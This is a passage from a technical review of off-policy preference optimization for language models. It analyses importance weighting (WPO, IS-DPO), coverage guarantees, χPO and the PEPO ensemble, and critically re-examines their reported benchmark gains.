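Ackermann and colleagues prove a guarantee for reward models trained with ratio weights. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average loss on pairs from the current policy, $\tilde\theta$ the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on $N$ old pairs, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters available. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

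$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the model class can fit random noise in $N$ samples. Both terms shrink as the dataset grows, but both are proportional to the largest possible weight.

With 60,000 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about $0.011\,WC$. Once $W$ exceeds 90, this term is larger than $C$, and the bound guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed $C$. In the log-normal model, about three of the pairs would have weights above 90 at 0.5 nats per response. The bound is a worst case, so the weights may still work at that distance, as the effective sample size suggests. The bound also assumes that the weights stay fixed during training, which holds for a separate reward model but not for DPO.

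Ackermann and colleagues tested exact weights in a toy experiment, and they worked under its favourable conditions. The "responses" were points in a two-dimensional square, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. When that network was retrained with the exact weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best one within three rounds. Ordinary RLHF improved at first and then got worse. The ratios can grow far less for a two-dimensional point than for a 200-token response.

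### Trading variance for bias

Methods for language models avoid the variance limit by making the weights more equal. One method, *flattening*, raises each ratio to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. This reduces the variance of the log weight from $s$ to $\eta^2 s$, so the usable fraction rises to $e^{-\eta^2 s}$.

The cost is bias. The average log ratio is $-s/2$ over the data and $+s/2$ over pairs from the current policy. Weights with power $\eta$ change the data's average to $-s/2+\eta s$, which is a fraction $\eta$ of the way. At 4 nats per response, where $s=16$, the choices for 60,000 pairs are:

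| Power $\eta$ | Effective pairs | Share of the shift corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 22,000 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 51,000 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 59,976 | 0.5% |

To keep a tenth of the pairs effective, a developer could correct about 38% of a 4-nat shift but only 14% of a 30-nat shift. With a dataset of this size, the weights must therefore be biased towards uniform, and the bias must grow as the policy moves further from the data, when correction matters most.

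The last row shows the effect of length normalization on ratio weights for 200-token responses. A pair whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean has 55 times the weight of a pair at the mean before normalization and 1.02 times afterwards.

WPO's likelihood weights have no denominator, so they don't fit this table, but they stay within a moderate range. In the earlier examples, a pair with two unlikely tokens had a weight of 0.15, and a pair made up entirely of the policy's most likely tokens had a weight of 1.20. If every weight in a dataset lies between those two values, the effective sample size is at least about 40% of the dataset.

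Zhou and colleagues plot the weights of responses sampled from their Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts. The weights vary considerably without alignment and vary least with sampled alignment. The plot shows how evenly WPO weights the policy's own responses, but the effective sample size of the training data would depend on the weights of the dataset's responses.

### What a cap keeps and what it discards

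IS-DPO keeps the power at one and caps the largest weights. Its best cap, $\log\epsilon=1$, limits every weight to 2.72. In the log-normal model at 0.5 nats per response, this cap raises the effective sample size from 8,100 to about 26,000 and removes 29% of the total weight. At 4 nats, it raises the effective sample size from less than one to about 2,500 but removes 93% of the total weight.

All the weight the cap removes belongs to pairs that are much more likely under the current policy than under the data policy. A looser cap of 148 ($\log\epsilon=5$) would remove only 69% of the total weight at 4 nats but leave about 270 effective pairs.

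Nguyen and colleagues tested different caps, with three random seeds for each, and their results fit this trade-off. The policy with the highest win rate also had the highest KL divergence from the reference policy, which suggests that tighter caps limited how much the policy improved.

Truncation pulls only the largest weights towards uniform, so IS-DPO can reduce a pair's influence without limit but never raise it above 2.72 times its initial level. At 30 nats, the median pair has a weight of $e^{-60}$ under the model, and only about one pair in 80 million would reach the cap. Training would have almost stopped by then, which is consistent with the plateau Nguyen and colleagues observed.

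### Weights within a few percent of one

Ackermann and colleagues raise the ratios to the power $\eta=0.001$, which flattens the weights far more than the variance limit requires. Flattening alone turns a log ratio of 100 into a weight of about 1.1. Their main runs also replace the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% data policy and 10% current policy, so no ratio can exceed 10 and no flattened weight can exceed about 1.002. A log ratio of $-100$ gives a weight of about 0.9. Even for a policy 30 nats from the data, most weights would lie within a few percent of one.

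They suggest that this power roughly matches the geometric mean of the token ratios, since the responses in their chatbot task have 106 tokens. The geometric mean would need a power of $1/106$, or about 0.01, so their weights are about ten times closer to uniform on a log scale than the geometric mean would make them.

It would be surprising if weights this close to one had a large effect, and the ablation suggests that most of the gain comes from elsewhere. The baseline trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The full method works in stages. After each stage, it retrains the reward model with weights, resets the value network (which predicts future reward) and the optimizer, and starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes on summarization with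 a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model:

| Run | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone, with the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in three stages. The weights account for at most the other 4.2 points, which also include the effect of the resets and any benefit of training a fresh reward model. For two stages, the remainder is 1.1 points.

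Each run used a single random seed, and results vary between seeds by more than the difference found in the ablation. In a separate test with the same nominal settings, the two-stage method reached 74.4% instead of 68.6%, and PPO reached 64.4% instead of 59.6%. The ablation therefore can't establish that the weights have any effect.

That separate test also varied the power $\eta$. With the ordinary denominator, the win rates were 74.3% at $\eta=0.001$, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. If weighting were responsible for much of the gain, multiplying the log weights by thirty should have moved the win rate in a consistent direction. But the lowest win rate came from a middle setting, which looks more like noise. All four settings beat PPO, but they also used the new KL reference and a retrained reward model.

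Ackermann and colleagues also trained on smaller datasets and found that performance declined gradually but stayed ahead of PPO. They present this as reassuring evidence about variance, which it is, but nearly uniform weights add little variance anyway. To isolate the effect of the weights, they would need to repeat the training over several seeds with every weight set to one, while still retraining the reward model at each stage and keeping the resets and the new KL reference.

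## Responses the dataset does not contain

Even exact weights with no variance would apply only to the pairs in the dataset, so weighting can't supply comparisons that annotators never made.

### A response with no term in the loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10. The dataset compares A with B many times but never contains C. Annotators prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when A's probability has grown relative to B's by a factor of $e\approx2.72$. Two very different policies meet that condition:

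| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 65.8%, 24.2%, 10.0% | 0.7%, 0.3%, 99.0% |
| Average DPO loss | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| IS-DPO weight of the AB pair | 0.79 | 0.0001 |
| On-policy comparisons that involve C | 36% | 99.8% |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.10 | 2.23 |

As in the three-response example of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, a policy can move nearly all its probability to the unseen response, C, without increasing the loss. Weighting multiplies the terms that compare A and B by a positive number, which doesn't change where their minimum lies and adds no term for C. For a policy that puts nearly all its probability on C, the true on-policy loss would consist almost entirely of comparisons with C, but the weighted loss contains none.

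Training will not necessarily move probability to C, even though the loss does not penalize doing so. If each response had its own softmax score, plain gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. C's probability would fall from 10% to 9%. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so C's probability could move either way.

### Nominal and effective support

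To justify their weights, Ackermann and colleagues rely on the fact that a softmax gives every response a positive probability, but this is only *nominal support*. The *effective support* of a finite dataset is much smaller, consisting of the responses it contains and any others similar enough for the model to generalize to them reliably.

When responses are long, those in the dataset cover almost none of the policy's probability. Two 200-token responses with a typical token probability of 0.7 together account for about $2\times10^{-31}$ of the policy's probability for their prompt. Nearly everything the policy might write is therefore an unseen response like C, and coverage depends on how far the network generalizes from the pair.

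### Why offline training needs more coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare how much coverage offline and online methods need. They start with the strongest condition, *global coverage*, which requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, prompt }x\text{ and response }y$$

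Their main analysis assumes that the reference policy generated the data. Since "every policy" includes one that always generates the same response, the condition sets a minimum on the reference probability of every response. For the 200-token responses above, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{31}$.

Global coverage is sufficient for DPO. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, measuring it on another policy's responses multiplies that error by at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ for each of the two responses in a comparison. DPO then falls short of the best RLHF objective value by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a bound that is too loose to be useful when $C_{\text{glo}}$ is $10^{31}$.

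Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even when its implicit reward is accurate on the data. Their proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy never generates C. Suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, so both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$, and C receives the rest. If $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.01$, C receives 63% of the probability at $\beta=0.01$, or 10% at $\beta=0.1$. The DPO loss does not change, because both rewards are off by the same amount.

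In the proof, the KL divergence becomes infinite because the reference policy gives C a probability of exactly zero. A real language model would give C a tiny positive probability. If that probability were $10^{-12}$, moving 63% of the policy's probability to C would add about 17 nats to the divergence, which would lower the RLHF objective by only 0.17 at $\beta=0.01$. The practical harm would then depend mostly on how good C is. The proof also shows that some policy with an accurate implicit reward fails, but does not show that training would find it.

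Online RLHF needs less coverage for two reasons. Developers can limit the output of a separate reward model, for example by clipping it to between $-R'$ and $R'$. And the KL penalty is an average over responses that the current policy writes during training. The final policy must do at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, which has a divergence of zero, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\le 2R'$$

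The data then has to cover only policies within this distance of the reference policy, which Song and colleagues call *local coverage*. This condition can still be hard to meet. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 40 nats, and by their calculation the ratio for a response with a 50% probability could be as large as $e^{80}$. The theorem separates the two kinds of method, but it doesn't guarantee that online RLHF will work well on a given dataset.

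Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. If the policy starts writing C, C enters the penalty straight away. In the table above, the penalty would favour the first policy over the second, which no weight on the AB pair can do. However, the penalty only pulls C's probability back towards its reference value, without measuring C's quality.

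Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summarization with three random seeds. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence fell from 69 nats under DPO to 49 under HyPO, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. With 1.4 billion parameters, the divergence fell from 45 to 27, and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still won less often than PPO, so the missing penalty explains only part of the gap between offline and online training.

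### When both responses lose probability

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the dispreferred one, an effect called *likelihood displacement*. Song and colleagues cite reports of it from three groups in 2024. Because probabilities add up to one, the probability lost by the pair shifts to other responses.

Some displacement follows from the way developers prepare the reference policy. An explanation from 2024 by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues assumes that the preferred responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's own. The average change in their log-probability is then

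$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This is never positive, so the average preferred response must become less likely as soon as the policy changes, whatever loss function is used. Song and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic because developers more often sample both responses from the same model. In that case, the formula applies to all the responses together, so preferred responses can gain probability, but only if dispreferred ones lose more on the log scale.

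Song and colleagues give an example in which displacement is useful. The reward is a linear function of two features, B's features lie halfway between those of A and C, and the data compares only A and B. The printed reward coefficients give A, B and C true rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1, which would make A the best response and contradict the claim that training correctly moves probability to C. Swapping the two coefficients gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, which fits the claim. A linear model fitted to the comparisons then scores B 4.5 above A, and therefore scores C 4.5 above B. Starting from equal probabilities, with $\beta=1$, the policy correctly ends with 99% on C, and both responses in the data become much less likely.

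However, the same comparisons would produce the same policy if C were a bad response that broke the linear pattern. In an experiment with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues trained on pairs from only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When they removed the features, so that nothing linked one response to another, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of quality. That result may depend on the set-up, since plain gradient descent would have lowered the average if each response had its own softmax score and all scores started equal.

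*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmful case in which a restricted model extrapolates wrongly and every response in the data loses probability. Both responses in a preference pair can therefore lose probability whether or not training is going well, so a developer has to look at the responses that gained probability to tell.

### Shrinking weights act like early stopping

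Nguyen and colleagues argue that IS-DPO handles missing responses by acting as a support constraint. When the current policy generates responses that the reference policy can't, the weighted loss covers only the responses that both policies can generate. They call the resulting bias a "blessing in disguise" because the method makes no updates based on unsupported responses.

Taken literally, the argument fails for language models because the support of a softmax reference policy includes every response. It makes more sense if "support" means the responses in the dataset. Let $m$ be the current policy's total probability on those responses. The weighted loss is then $m^2$ times the average loss over pairs drawn from the policy restricted to those responses. Nguyen and colleagues omit this factor when they call the two objectives equivalent, but it is what slows training. In the example with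 A, B and C, $m$ falls from 0.90 under the first policy to 0.01 under the second, so $m^2$ falls from 0.81 to 0.0001.

Suppose unweighted training would steadily lower the log-probability of each response in a pair by a total of 50. Under IS-DPO, after each has fallen by $d$, the pair's weight is $e^{-2d}$, so every step is smaller than the last. The same number of steps lowers each log-probability by only 2.3, and training for twice as long adds just 0.3. WPO slows the fall much less. For 200-token responses without weight alignment, its weight shrinks only as $e^{-d/100}$, and each log-probability falls by about 41.

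The experiments fit this account. As the average ratio falls, updates come from fewer samples. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarization task, the other methods typically peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. It did so without the evaluation set that ordinary early stopping needs.

But the weights stop training once the old responses have become unlikely, whether or not the policy is at its best. If both responses in a pair have lost probability and the policy still ranks them wrongly, IS-DPO has almost no gradient left to correct the mistake. Nothing in the weighted loss pulls the policy back from C, either. Training would also slow down if C were the best response. In the linear example above, the weight of the AB pair would be about 0.00001 by the time the policy had 99% of its probability on C. "Support constraint" is therefore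 too strong a term, because the weights limit how far old comparisons can push the policy but contain no information about which responses it should move toward.

### Pessimism through a chi-squared penalty

Research on offline reinforcement learning deals with poor coverage through *pessimism*, which means giving less credit to an estimated reward when the data provides little support for it. Huang and colleagues apply this idea in $\chi^2$-Preference Optimization ($\chi$PO). Where DPO uses $\log z$ in its implicit reward, with $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\chi$PO uses

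$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

$\chi$PO behaves much like DPO for responses that have become less likely, because the logarithm dominates there, but the linear term dominates for responses that have become much more likely. At $\beta=0.01$, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gets $e^{100}$ times the relative probability under DPO, but its ratio $z$ rises by only about 100 under $\chi$PO.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO and $\chi$PO respond very differently to responses missing from the data. With $n$ preference pairs, a safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but which is which must be learned from the data. A fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. With 60,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears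 in the data. Both possible reward assignments then fit the data equally well under any fixed set of weights. If training settles on the wrong one, DPO at $\beta=0.01$ puts almost all its probability on the rare response with zero reward. With the same wrong reward and the same $\beta$, $\chi$PO gives that response a probability of 0.04% and puts nearly all the rest on the safe response.

A higher $\beta$ would also prevent this failure. With this many pairs, DPO fails only when $\beta$ is below about 0.045, and at $\beta=0.1$ it gives the safe response a probability of 99%. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no value of $\beta$ works. They also show that adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, which directly rewards keeping the old responses likely, isn't enough in general.

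Their guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$. This equals the mean squared ratio weight of a single response, the same quantity that determines the effective sample size under ratio weighting. $\chi$PO therefore penalizes the kind of drift that makes ratio weights unusable. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$ and a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy's average true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most roughly

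$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward, $V_{\max}$ the largest difference between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model can represent. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

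The theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses, that the Bradley-Terry model holds, and that the trained model can represent the ideal $\chi$PO policy. The best $\beta$ depends on a coverage coefficient, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$, that nobody knows in advance. Without it, the guarantee is weaker because the coefficient is squared inside the root. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is already about 22,000 when the largest reward is 5.

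The bound on implicit rewards matters most for unseen responses. The $\chi$PO loss, like DPO's, has no term for C, so a policy that puts 99% of its probability on C can still minimize it. Such a policy would give C an implicit reward about 16 higher than A's at $\beta=1$, which the theorem rules out when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The $\chi$PO loss also clips reward differences, but only for pairs in the dataset. The protection against C comes from combining the new function with the bound, which training doesn't automatically enforce. $\chi$PO may still help in practice. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarization experiments, it was the only earlier method that did not overoptimize at $\beta=0.01$.

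### An ensemble for data of unknown origin

Like IS-DPO, $\chi$PO has the weakness of relying on the reference policy having generated the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), uses disagreement between models as a sign of poor coverage.

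PEPO splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To generate text, it adjusts the resulting models' probabilities to a common scale, gives each response the lowest probability any model assigns it, and then renormalizes. Suppose that, after the adjustment, one model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%, while another gives them 65%, 25% and 10%. The minimums are 30%, 10% and 10%, which renormalize to 60%, 20% and 20%. C falls well below the first model's 60% because the second model gave it only 10%.

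Nobody can compute the renormalized probabilities for real text, but PEPO can sample from them. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability from the member that produced it. In the example, it would accept half the draws. A faster version approximates this rule one token at a time.

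This works for C only if the members disagree about it. They start from the same model, so they may extrapolate to C in the same wrong way, and the minimum would then be as high as any single member's estimate.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that, like the one for $\chi$PO, depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy. It requires no knowledge of the data policy or the coverage coefficient, but it applies only to the *tabular* setting, where prompts and responses are finite in number and the model learns about each response separately. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{901}$ responses of 200 tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful for ordinary text. The theorem would also require more than 14,000 ensemble members, whereas two or three were enough to stabilize training in the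 experiments.

The experimental results are therefore better support for PEPO than the theorem. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often the result beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Each method's best checkpoint gave these results:

| Starting model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO with a fine-tuning loss |
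|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

They also found that stopping DPO at its lowest evaluation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint, so the usual form of early stopping is not a reliable alternative. Generation is slower with PEPO because every member must score the text, and PEPO does not produce a single model that developers can train further. With too many members, each is trained on too little data and the win rate falls.

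$\chi$PO's guarantee covers general models but assumes a known data policy, while PEPO's allows an unknown data policy but holds only in the tabular setting. Neither applies to a neural network trained on UltraFeedback, which needs a guarantee that covers both general models and unknown data policies. Barla and colleagues list this gap as an open problem.

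## Gains over unweighted DPO

Without such a guarantee, the case for weighting rests on experiments. The clearest gains for both WPO and IS-DPO come from the papers that introduced them. Two independent groups have tested WPO and got much weaker results.

### WPO on UltraFeedback

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B with DPO and with WPO. They ran each combination with five random seeds and gave both methods the same settings, including $\beta=0.01$. They used either the public UltraFeedback pairs or "hybrid" data, which combine the starting model's own responses with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations across seeds, and the gain in the ordinary win rate.

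| Model and data | DPO | WPO | Gain | Gain without length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 20.6% ± 0.7 | 24.4% ± 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 28.2% ± 0.5 | 33.8% ± 1.3 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral, hybrid | 37.9% ± 1.2 | 42.0% ± 1.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3, hybrid | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 45.8% ± 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Three of the length-controlled gains are more than four times their standard errors, so seed variation is unlikely to explain them. The gain for Llama 3 on hybrid data is only about twice its standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level with five runs of each method. Differences between seeds reflect only variation in training, because the same judge scored every run on the same 805 prompts.

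WPO's largest gain over DPO, 5.6 points, was with Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, where DPO did worst. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate by only 2.2 points, from 26.0% to 28.2%, and lowered its ordinary win rate from 25.3% to 24.0%. WPO may therefore have avoided damage that a better-tuned DPO run would also have avoided.

Zhou and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions, with an older GPT-4 model as the judge. WPO won between 55% and 60% of direct comparisons with DPO, counting ties as half a win. The average scores out of ten hardly differed (7.36 and 7.37 for Mistral on UltraFeedback), and regrading identical answers could move a score by 0.1, so Zhou and colleagues relied on the direct comparisons.

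Zhou and colleagues' best-known result is a length-controlled win rate of 76.7% with Gemma 2 9B. That run used a stronger starting model and a separate reward model to rank the responses. They report no DPO run on the same data, so the figure isn't evidence about the effect of the weighting.

### Other losses and longer training

The same weights also raised win rates with other losses. On Mistral and UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO, from 21.5% to 21.9% with SimPO and from 14.9% to 21.1% with KTO. The IPO result is the most useful because the unweighted SimPO and KTO figures come from models released by other groups, so those comparisons also include any differences in training. For weighted KTO, Zhou and colleagues made a further change by rescaling the weights in each batch to give desirable and undesirable responses equal totals.

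Unweighted IPO (25.0%) did slightly better than weighted DPO (24.4%). In this set-up, replacing the loss helped at least as much as weighting the pairs, and doing both helped the most.

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral on UltraFeedback with both methods for five passes through the data. DPO's performance dropped sharply after the second pass, while WPO's stayed roughly level. DPO's best result at the end of any pass was below WPO's.

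### The cost in mathematics

The gains on chat benchmarks did not carry over to mathematics. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level word problems with exact answers, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste:

| Model and data | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.9% | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Mistral, hybrid | 38.9% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 75.8% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
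| Llama 3, hybrid | 75.8% | 75.1% | 66.7% |

WPO did worse than DPO in three of the four settings. The 8.4-point drop for Llama 3 on hybrid data is far larger than sampling error on the benchmark's 1,319 questions would explain, although Zhou and colleagues report only one figure per method, with no spread across seeds. WPO also scored 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than DPO in all four settings on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

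Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses in mathematics to an "alignment tax", the tendency of preference training to harm other abilities. But unweighted DPO trained on the same hybrid pairs and lost less than one point. Unless the difference comes from a single unlucky run, the weights made the loss much larger. The hybrid setting is also where the weights improved AlpacaEval 2 results the least.

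### WPO under a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues included DPO and WPO as baselines in their work on reward models. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label the training pairs and to measure how often each trained policy beat the reference responses in the dataset.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 43.7% ± 0.7 | 47.0% ± 2.2 | +3.3 |
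| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | +1.0 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | −0.3 |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | +1.2 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | −1.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | −3.1 |

WPO beat DPO in three settings and lost to it in three, with an average difference of 0.1 points. Ackermann and colleagues write that WPO gives "a consistent improvement" over DPO, but their results don't support this.

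Only the first row of the table uses more than one seed. Its gain of 3.3 points is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not significant with three runs per method. If the other settings vary as much between seeds, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Most of the remaining differences are smaller than that, so the table is weak evidence either for or against WPO.

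The test also differs from the original in ways that could hide a real benefit. The starting model wrote the responses, so there was less mismatch to correct than with UltraFeedback. Ackermann and colleagues used the length-normalized weight, apparently without the alignment step that supplied most of the gain in Zhou and colleagues' ablation. They also used $\beta=0.1$, the best of four values they had tried on Pythia 1B, and DPO's own weighting factor has more influence at that value.

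These differences don't fully explain the disagreement about longer training. Ackermann and colleagues stopped training with both methods after 100,000 of the 278,496 pairs because results got worse with more data. WPO is therefore not always stable in longer training, although it was over five passes on UltraFeedback.

### WPO in speech generation

In October 2026, Vu, Zhao and Wang extended the testing of WPO from text to speech in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. They trained two text-to-speech systems, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, which generate speech tokens in sequence as a language model generates words, so preference methods apply to them directly. In each pair, the preferred response was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger synthesizer, and the dispreferred response was the system's own output.

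They measured intelligibility by running the generated speech through a speech recognizer and counting the words it got wrong. The table gives this word error rate (lower is better) on two test sets after two passes through the data at $\beta=0.1$.

| System and expert | LibriTTS: before, DPO, WPO | SEED: before, DPO, WPO |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87%, 4.59%, 4.81% | 4.27%, 6.33%, 6.58% |
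| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.87%, 3.27%, 3.22% | 4.27%, 2.60%, 3.29% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50%, 18.12%, 13.03% | 4.27%, 5.25%, 4.58% |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.50%, 7.54%, 7.59% | 4.27%, 4.46%, 4.77% |

WPO had a lower error rate than DPO in three of these eight comparisons. Vu and colleagues also tried a staged method that starts with targets made partly of the system's own speech, and with that method, WPO did better in four of eight. These results are single point estimates, and several of the differences are tiny.

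WPO helped most when DPO failed badly. With recordings as the expert speech and $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the original WPO experiments, DPO raised CosyVoice's error rate on LibriTTS from 3.87% to 29.78%, while WPO raised it to 25.57%. Two losses that treat the preferred and dispreferred responses separately kept the error rate between 3.67% and 3.77% at both values of $\beta$. Changing the loss helped at least as much as adding weights, as it did with IPO in the original experiments.

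The DPO baseline in this study was not strictly unweighted. Every method used a separate weight based on how likely the preferred speech was under the starting model, relative to the system's own attempt. In an ablation, Vu and colleagues found that a constant weight did as well or better. Comparing DPO with WPO still isolates the effect of WPO's weight, but only when this other weight is also applied.

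### IS-DPO on summaries and dialogue

The evidence for ratio weights in DPO comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. In their main experiment, a gold reward model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and then judged the trained policies' summaries against the preferred ones. They trained for two passes over the data at several values of $\beta$, with three seeds, and compared IS-DPO with DPO, $\chi$PO, DPO with a fine-tuning loss, and DPO with a length penalty.

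IS-DPO had the highest average win rate across the values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, it reached this result at a much lower KL divergence than DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and still performed better, so its advantage in this task does not come only from stopping early.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained for one pass at $\beta=0.05$ on two public datasets. The first two columns below give win rates for models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, measured against the preferred responses in that dataset. The last two columns are for models trained on UltraFeedback.

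| Method | Dialogue, judged by a reward model | Dialogue, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% ± 0.5 | 71.1% ± 0.6 | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% ± 0.8 | 58.0% ± 1.0 | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3% ± 1.5 | 67.2% ± 1.4 | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% ± 0.6 | 74.0% ± 0.9 | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The gains on dialogue, 2.8 and 2.9 points over DPO, are well outside the variation between seeds. IS-DPO also came first under both judges, which strengthens the result because their rankings differ sharply elsewhere. The reward model ranked DPO with a length penalty second among these methods, while GPT-4 ranked it last by nine points.

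The UltraFeedback results are much weaker. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO gains 0.52 points over DPO, or about four of the benchmark's 805 prompts, and $\chi$PO leads IS-DPO by the same amount. The MT-Bench gain of 0.05 is smaller than the shift Zhou and colleagues saw when GPT-4 graded the same answers twice, although the set-ups differ. IS-DPO therefore has no clear advantage over DPO on the only dataset used to test both weighting methods.

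### Smaller steps

Where the gains are real, they may come simply from smaller updates, because WPO's weights are mostly below one and can fall during training. The gains therefore don't show that the weights worked by making old data resemble fresh samples.

Adam cancels a constant rescaling of the loss, but it would not fully cancel a decline in the average weight over a short run. One pass over 63,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 490 steps, while Adam with its usual settings averages squared gradients over roughly 1,000 steps. If the average weight halved at a steady rate and nothing else changed, the final updates would be about 35% smaller than without weights. WPO would then resemble DPO with a learning rate that falls faster.

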